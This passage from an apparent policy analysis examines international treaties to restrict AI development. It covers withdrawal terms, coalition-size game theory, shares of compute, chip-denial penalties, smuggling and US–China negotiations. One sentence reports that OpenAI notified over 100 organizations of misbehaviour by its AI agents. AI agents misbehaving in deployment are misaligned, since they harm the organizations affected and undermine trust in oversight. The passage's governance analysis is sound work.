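Both drafts allow a member to withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a formula from arms control treaties. During those 12 months, it must hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. After it withdraws, members could still attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

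A country that had to surrender its chips would gain much less by leaving than one in the ten-country example. But the departing country would have to cooperate in the surrender, and a government that wanted to race would have a strong reason to keep its chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Threatening the United States or China would be even harder, because both have nuclear weapons that could reach the country making the threat.

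### Whether a great power would accept such terms

Many people doubt that any great power would sign. The United States would give up its lead in AI, admit Chinese inspectors to its data centres and need China's agreement to relax the rules later. China would face similar demands. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, partly because it would have removed the veto over punishments. The US–China agreement avoids that problem by giving both leaders a veto, but this weakens enforcement against them.

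Some American critics also expect China to cheat. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defence think tank, argues that China has repeatedly accepted the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop others from enforcing its obligations. On 8 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Center for American Progress, 2026).

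Bessent's remark fits two of the games in the previous section. If the United States would pause once it was sure that China would too, the countries face a trust dilemma, and good verification could solve it. If the United States would race even then, they face a Prisoners' Dilemma, and verification would help only if each side could also punish cheating.

Scher and colleagues agree that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to accept their terms. They expect governments to sign only if leaders come to believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. Such leaders would find harsh exit terms acceptable because they would already see leaving as losing access to chips and risking a catastrophe. This explains why a government might sign, but the exit terms matter most if a later government no longer shares the fear, and that government would be the least willing to give up its chips.

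### Other designs

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, and Gan tested a version of it. The deal starts with the United States and China, and in the project's scenario their actions delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A doesn't rely on a departing country to dismantle its own chips. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country could hold a switch that disables computing power its rival has built since the deal. Alternatively, the United States could put its new data centres in Mongolia and China could put its own in Canada. Each country could then destroy its rival's new data centres, which would be nearby, without attacking the rival's territory.

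This makes the penalty for leaving more credible, since it would be quick and easy to impose. But it doesn't cover chips that existed before the deal, and a government might use its switch first if it wrongly suspected cheating. Mongolia and Canada would also become essential participants, with the power to demand payment or seize the data centres. Scher and colleagues mention both measures as possible additions to their draft agreement but do not include them.

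Plan A would also let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability. That would reduce what any one country could gain by breaking away, but increase the number of countries that could do so.

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a design that resembles a climate club. A new international organization would certify countries whose rules for civilian AI met a common standard. Certified countries could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified ones, and refuse to sell them specialized chips. The organization could make these restrictions a condition of certification, so that every member would have to help penalize outsiders. As in Nordhaus's club, staying out would become more expensive as membership grew. However, the proposal covers only civilian AI, so a government could keep its certificate while running a military AI programme.

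Under other proposals, members have few obligations until AI reaches a danger point. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* presents a treaty covering civilian and military models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Government AI safety institutes would audit these models, and states would have to pause development if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. The computing limit is unrelated to how many countries must ratify the treaty, although the group says the treaty needs the United States and China to be effective.

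A country with no developers near the limit would give up almost nothing by joining such a treaty. A country with leading developers might also find it easier to sign while a pause was only a possibility. But the leading countries would still face the hardest decision later, when the institutes called for a pause. They would have to obey just when the models were most valuable, and each state would be responsible for enforcing the pause on its own developers.

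### What governments have agreed

No government has adopted any of these proposals. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue channel on the risks and benefits of AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that they scheduled a follow-up exchange for November. The agreement doesn't restrict AI development in either country. It resembles the early steps in MIRI's gradual route, but talks of this kind require so little of either government that they don't show whether either would accept limits.

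In mid-November 2026, the United States and its partners signed the San Francisco Declaration to protect the technologies and supply chains behind AI, particularly from China. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026) reports nine signatories, while Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports ten. The partners include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times' report. American officials expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later.

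This declaration doesn't restrict AI development either. It is meant to help the signatories develop AI securely. It sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Several signatories, along with the Netherlands, are important to the chip supply chain, so a coalition to deny chips to outsiders would need many of the same countries. But the declaration unites them against China, which MIRI's coalition would need as a leader.

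The declaration belongs to Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative that about two dozen countries have joined. China leads a competing coalition, and Kazakhstan belongs to both, according to CTech. Outlook Business' *China or US* reports that the US State Department has drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they could lose access to the American group if they also join the Chinese one. The penalty would apply to countries that join the rival group, not to those that stay out of both. If it worked, it would divide the countries that a worldwide agreement would later have to bring together.

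## The coalition size the models predict for AI restrictions

Drafters of an AI agreement need to know how many countries will join and how many must join for the restriction to work. Coalition models predict the first number from what each country gains by joining or staying out. The second depends on the technology, which determines which countries could do what the agreement forbids and how soon. An agreement with 150 members could fail because it lacked the one country able to break it, while one with only two members could work for a year or two.

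A limit on computing power illustrates the difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. The table shows how long a country would need for training runs of two sizes, on the rough assumption that each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Chips | Share of world capacity | Run of 10²⁴ operations | Run of 10²⁷ operations |
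|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Under 0.0001% | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,710 | 0.01% | 17 days | 46 years |
| 171,000 | 1% | 4 hours | 5.6 months |

MIRI's drafts limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations. A country could exceed that in under three weeks with 1,710 chips, which would cost about $53 million at Scher and colleagues' 2025 price. Almost any government could afford this, so a ban at that level needs nearly worldwide coverage. If only runs above 10²⁷ operations were dangerous, an agreement among a few countries would be enough for now. But Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms and data to make models trained at any given scale more capable, so a limit that is safe today may have to be lowered later.

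### What each model predicts

Some harms from AI grow with the total amount of AI. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehaviour by its AI agents. If more agents cause more such incidents, one country's restraint helps all the others a little, as a cut in emissions does. For identical countries, the basic model then predicts that about three will join an agreement to restrict AI. Their restraint reduces the harm somewhat even if no other country restricts AI.

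The prediction is different if a single unrestrained developer could cause the harm. Every country able to build the dangerous system must then refrain from building it, much as every country must stop a disease to eradicate it. Suppose five countries are equally capable, and use the illustrative values from Aarne and Petrie's model. A country gets 1 for keeping the agreement, 1.5 for winning a race, and 0 for losing or for a catastrophe. A race has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

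If one country refuses to join and the other four hold back anyway, the one that refuses expects 1.35, which is more than it would get by joining. But the other four would get nothing, and each could expect 0.27 by racing instead, so they would abandon the agreement. A country that foresees this expects only 0.27 from refusing, so it joins.

All five countries are pivotal here, so a threshold requiring all of them is credible. A threshold requiring all ten countries wasn't credible in the emissions example, because nine would still gain by going ahead without the tenth. But one refusal is enough to start the race, and each additional country that has to join makes a refusal more likely. A country with a clear lead might also refuse unless the others offered it concessions, as in the two-player version.

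If members penalize outsiders, the number of countries that join depends on how much outsiders lose. In the ten-country example, a large enough penalty raised the limit from three members to all ten. For AI, the most plausible penalty is withholding chips, and its strength depends on who makes them.

### Counting capacity instead of countries

Most countries have very little of the computing power that an AI agreement would restrict. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. An agreement between these two countries alone would therefore cover more than four fifths of the total, while an agreement among all the others, more than 190 countries, would cover about 18 percent.

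The exact shares depend on what researchers count. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but its chips are weaker on average, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data. The report puts the American share of new computing power at 78 percent in the first half of 2026. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes much more even figures from the Chinese engineer Wu Hequan, but those are for computing capacity in general. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China will have 15 percent of AI computing power in 2031, Europe 5 percent and other countries outside the United States 11 percent.

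| What the figures count | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI computing power acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| AI computing power in 2031 (assumed) | about 69% | 15% | 16% |
| All computing capacity, 2026 | 46% | 21% | 33% |

The countries that usually lead in international negotiations have little of this capacity. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than a single American site in Indiana. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major publicly known AI data centres in operation. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia, China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

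Ownership of the world's AI computing power is also concentrated. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The United States could therefore restrict much of the computing power in other countries by regulating its own companies, although host governments that disagreed with the restriction could seize the data centres.

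A country's share of computing power can exaggerate how far behind it is. The United States has roughly seven times China's computing power, but its leading companies are only six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals, according to Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. This is partly because knowledge spreads between countries more easily than chips do. Chinese developers also publish many of their models openly, so a third country can start from a nearly up-to-date model even if it couldn't have trained one.

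Unequal capacity also changes the basic model's prediction. Suppose that AI development anywhere harms every country equally, and that a country with twice the capacity can hold back twice as much at the same cost per unit. With these assumptions, a member stays in a coalition of m countries only if

the other members' combined capacity ≥ (m − 1)²/2 × its own capacity.

For identical countries, this gives the usual limit of three members. If any two members differ in capacity, a coalition of three breaks up, and a pair lasts only if the larger country has at most twice the capacity of the smaller. The United States has 72 percent of the world's capacity, so it would need partners with a combined share of at least 36 percent, but all other countries together have only 28 percent. It would therefore refuse any agreement that required members to do what is best for them as a group.

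China could pay the United States to join. In an agreement between the two, China would gain 67 in the model's units, because it benefits so much from American restraint, while the United States would lose 26. Both would gain without any payment under more modest terms, in which each country gave the other's interests less than about 28 percent as much weight as its own. These results assume that AI would harm all countries equally. If the United States expected to suffer more than others, it would be more willing to join.

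### How the required coalition grows with time

A short pause needs few members, because only the countries close behind the leader could reach the frontier before it ends. Suppose eight countries want to know which of them must take part in a pause in AI development. Country A is at the frontier, and the table shows how long each of the others would need to reach A's present level on its own. The times with constant computing power are illustrative assumptions.

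| Country | Years needed with constant computing power | Years needed if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 3 | 1.9 |
| D | 5 | 2.6 |
| E | 8 | 3.4 |
| F | 14 | 4.4 |
| G | 20 | 5.1 |
| H | 40 | 6.5 |

The right-hand column uses the growth rate that Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide. It also borrows an assumption from Gan, that a country needs four times as much computing power to do research twice as fast. Research then speeds up by about 58 percent a year. A country that would need T years at its present speed needs

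ln(1 + 0.458T)/0.458

years instead. This shortens the wait most for the countries that are furthest behind. Country B saves only about two months, while country H reaches the frontier in 6.5 years instead of 40.

A halt works only if every country that could reach the frontier before it ends has joined.

| Length of the halt | Members needed if outsiders' computing power is constant | Members needed if it grows |
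|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 3 |
| 4 years | 3 | 5 |
| 6 years | 4 | 7 |
| 10 years | 5 | 8 |

As computing power grows, the required coalition rises from one country to seven within six years, even though no country's preferences change. Throughout, the basic model predicts that three or fewer countries will join. Scher and colleagues think a halt might have to last for decades, which on these assumptions would require every country in the table.

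The growth column probably overstates the speed of the weakest countries, since G and H might lack the electricity, engineers or money to expand so fast. The constant column ignores better algorithms. If they made research 58 percent faster each year, the wait would shrink as much as in the growth column, even if no outsider obtained another chip. AI might also become dangerous before or after it reaches A's present level. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long a developer would need to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

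Real countries can also change rank. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build AI data centres, mainly because projects there move fastest. India would rise from fifth place to second if it could build a year faster. A treaty that fixed its list of essential members at the start might therefore have the wrong countries on it a few years later.

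Countries that join late have a strong bargaining position. In a six-year halt, country G isn't needed for the first five years, so it has little reason to join early. By the fifth year it could end the halt, and the members might pay a lot to prevent that. A country that expects such a payment has a reason to build up its AI capacity in the meantime, just as payments in climate treaties can lead countries to delay joining. Members could avoid this by signing up G while it is still far behind and would accept a smaller payment.

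### Chips as a club penalty

Denying chips to outsiders can persuade them to join, and it slows down those that don't. In the example, if denial kept outsiders' computing power constant, a six-year halt would need four members instead of seven.

An outsider that makes no chips loses more each year it is denied them. If its computing power would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, after three years it has one sixteenth of what it would have had. On Gan's assumption, its research is then about a quarter as fast. It also loses the commercial uses of AI, which may matter more to a government that never planned to build superintelligence.

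In the ten-country club, each new member adds the same amount to the penalty on outsiders, but in a chip club a few suppliers account for almost all of the penalty. They include TSMC in Taiwan, ASML in the Netherlands and the makers of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for this memory. A chip club therefore reaches critical mass when the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have joined, however many other countries there are. Any of these four countries can also weaken the penalty by selling to outsiders.

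Suppliers lose few sales by turning outsiders away while chips are scarce. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that AI companies want to expand faster than chip production allows. When Nvidia stopped making a chip for Chinese customers in early 2026, it used the capacity to meet American demand for its next generation of chips, according to IFP, an American think tank. But an agreement that halted AI development in the member countries would reduce their own demand for chips. Suppliers would then lose more sales by refusing foreign customers, and their governments would find the penalty harder to maintain.

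Smuggling weakens the penalty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Some of these chips may have come through Malaysia. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. So a chip club would need the cooperation of trading hubs that have no advanced AI developers. It would also have to control remote access, because a company can rent computing power abroad without importing a chip.

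### Whether denial makes outsiders self-sufficient

China is the main test of chip denial, since the United States has restricted its access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so together they provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

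Much of Huawei's output depends on foreign parts. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained through smuggling. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could use only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects China's memory production to grow quickly, but Nvidia's chips will improve too. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's usable supply of this memory in 2028, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

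Critics object that denying a country a technology gives it a reason to build the industry it lacks. Chinese firms' demand for domestic alternatives is growing, and Huawei expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).

Beijing has also turned down some of the chips that Washington was willing to sell. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would let Nvidia sell China its H200, the most powerful AI chip yet approved for the country, as McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, describes. Nvidia had made about 250,000 of them by early March 2026, when it reportedly stopped to wait for Chinese import approval. In November about 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale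 imports, according to a Reuters report quoted by Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*

Several Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, so they evidently wanted the chips. Their government may have limited imports to protect Huawei, or to avoid depending on a supplier that could cut China off again. Either way, a government that limits such imports itself probably has less to fear from a threat to withhold them.

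An outsider can also learn to do more with fewer chips. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think, a small open model, matches xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. This shows that developers can match an existing model with far fewer resources, though matching a model is easier than building a better one. Weaker chips are still a disadvantage. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that the company ran most of its existing services on Western hardware.

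Suppose, for illustration, that chip denial at first costs an outsider 40 a year, that joining would cost it 30 a year, and that its growing chip industry reduces the cost of denial by a fifth each year. Denial then costs 32 in the second year and 25.6 in the third, when it becomes less than the cost of joining and the outsider prefers to stay out. The penalty works best as a threat that members never have to carry out, because an outsider has less reason to build its own industry before they cut it off. The threat has lost some of its force against China, which has already spent years building a chip industry. It is much stronger against countries that have no chip industry to expand.

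It is hard to tell how much of China's progress is a response to the controls, because its government might have wanted its own chip industry anyway. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026) concludes that controls can delay China but can't secure a lasting American lead. McGuire wants to keep them because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Both can be right, since delaying China by several years would help a short pause a great deal but would do little for one lasting several decades.

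The target can also retaliate. After the United States tightened its controls, China cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets. According to SemiAnalysis, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to restart these supplies. Retaliation is also a problem in Hagen and Schneider's model, and it is worse when the target controls something that the members need.

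### Penalizing a country until it joins, or excluding a rival

A club penalty works because a country can escape it by joining. If the penalty continues after the country joins, it makes joining and staying out worse by the same amount, so it gives the country no reason to join.

Suppose again that chip denial costs an outsider 40 and joining costs it 30. If denial ends when the country joins, it loses 30 by joining and 40 by staying out, so it joins. If denial continues, it loses 70 by joining and 40 by staying out, so it stays out. A country that is unsure joins only if it thinks there is at least a 75 percent chance that the members will end the denial. If denial cost it 80, a 37.5 percent chance would be enough, so a club needs a larger penalty when outsiders trust it less.

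Many supporters of American chip controls aren't trying to bring China into an agreement. Fedasiuk (2026), in *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”*, wants the United States to export AI computing power to the world but not to China. The AI company Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and shouldn't make it easier for China's government to catch up. These proposals are meant to keep China behind, and they don't set a level of restraint that would allow it to buy the chips.

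Some proposals combine exclusion with negotiation. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the United States to keep its chip restrictions on China and said slowing AI worldwide would require China's cooperation. China's state-run Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends extending the American lead partly to gain leverage in negotiations. That leverage depends on China believing the United States would give up some of its lead in return for restraint.

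The United States could make such an offer. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as a choice between trading chip access with China and enforcing the controls strictly, but calls a middle path more likely. So far, Lutnick has linked chip sales to magnets and minerals, not to limits on AI. A club would instead have to specify what restraint it wanted, how inspectors would check it, and which chips China could then buy. But chips sold as a reward would help China catch up faster if it later broke the agreement, so members might supply them only in monitored data centres.

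Exclusion can still be useful if the aim is to slow down without China. Parrack argues that the United States could slow its AI research because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading American company has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which may make its research about 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. On that estimate, the American company could slow to just over half its full speed before the Chinese company matched its pace of research.

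This kind of slowdown requires only one country, the United States, as long as the American advantage lasts and the aim is just to stay ahead. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. Even if neither happens, American restraint doesn't slow China's research. If a Chinese company working at its present speed could build a dangerous system before anyone knew how to control it, the coalition would have to include China.
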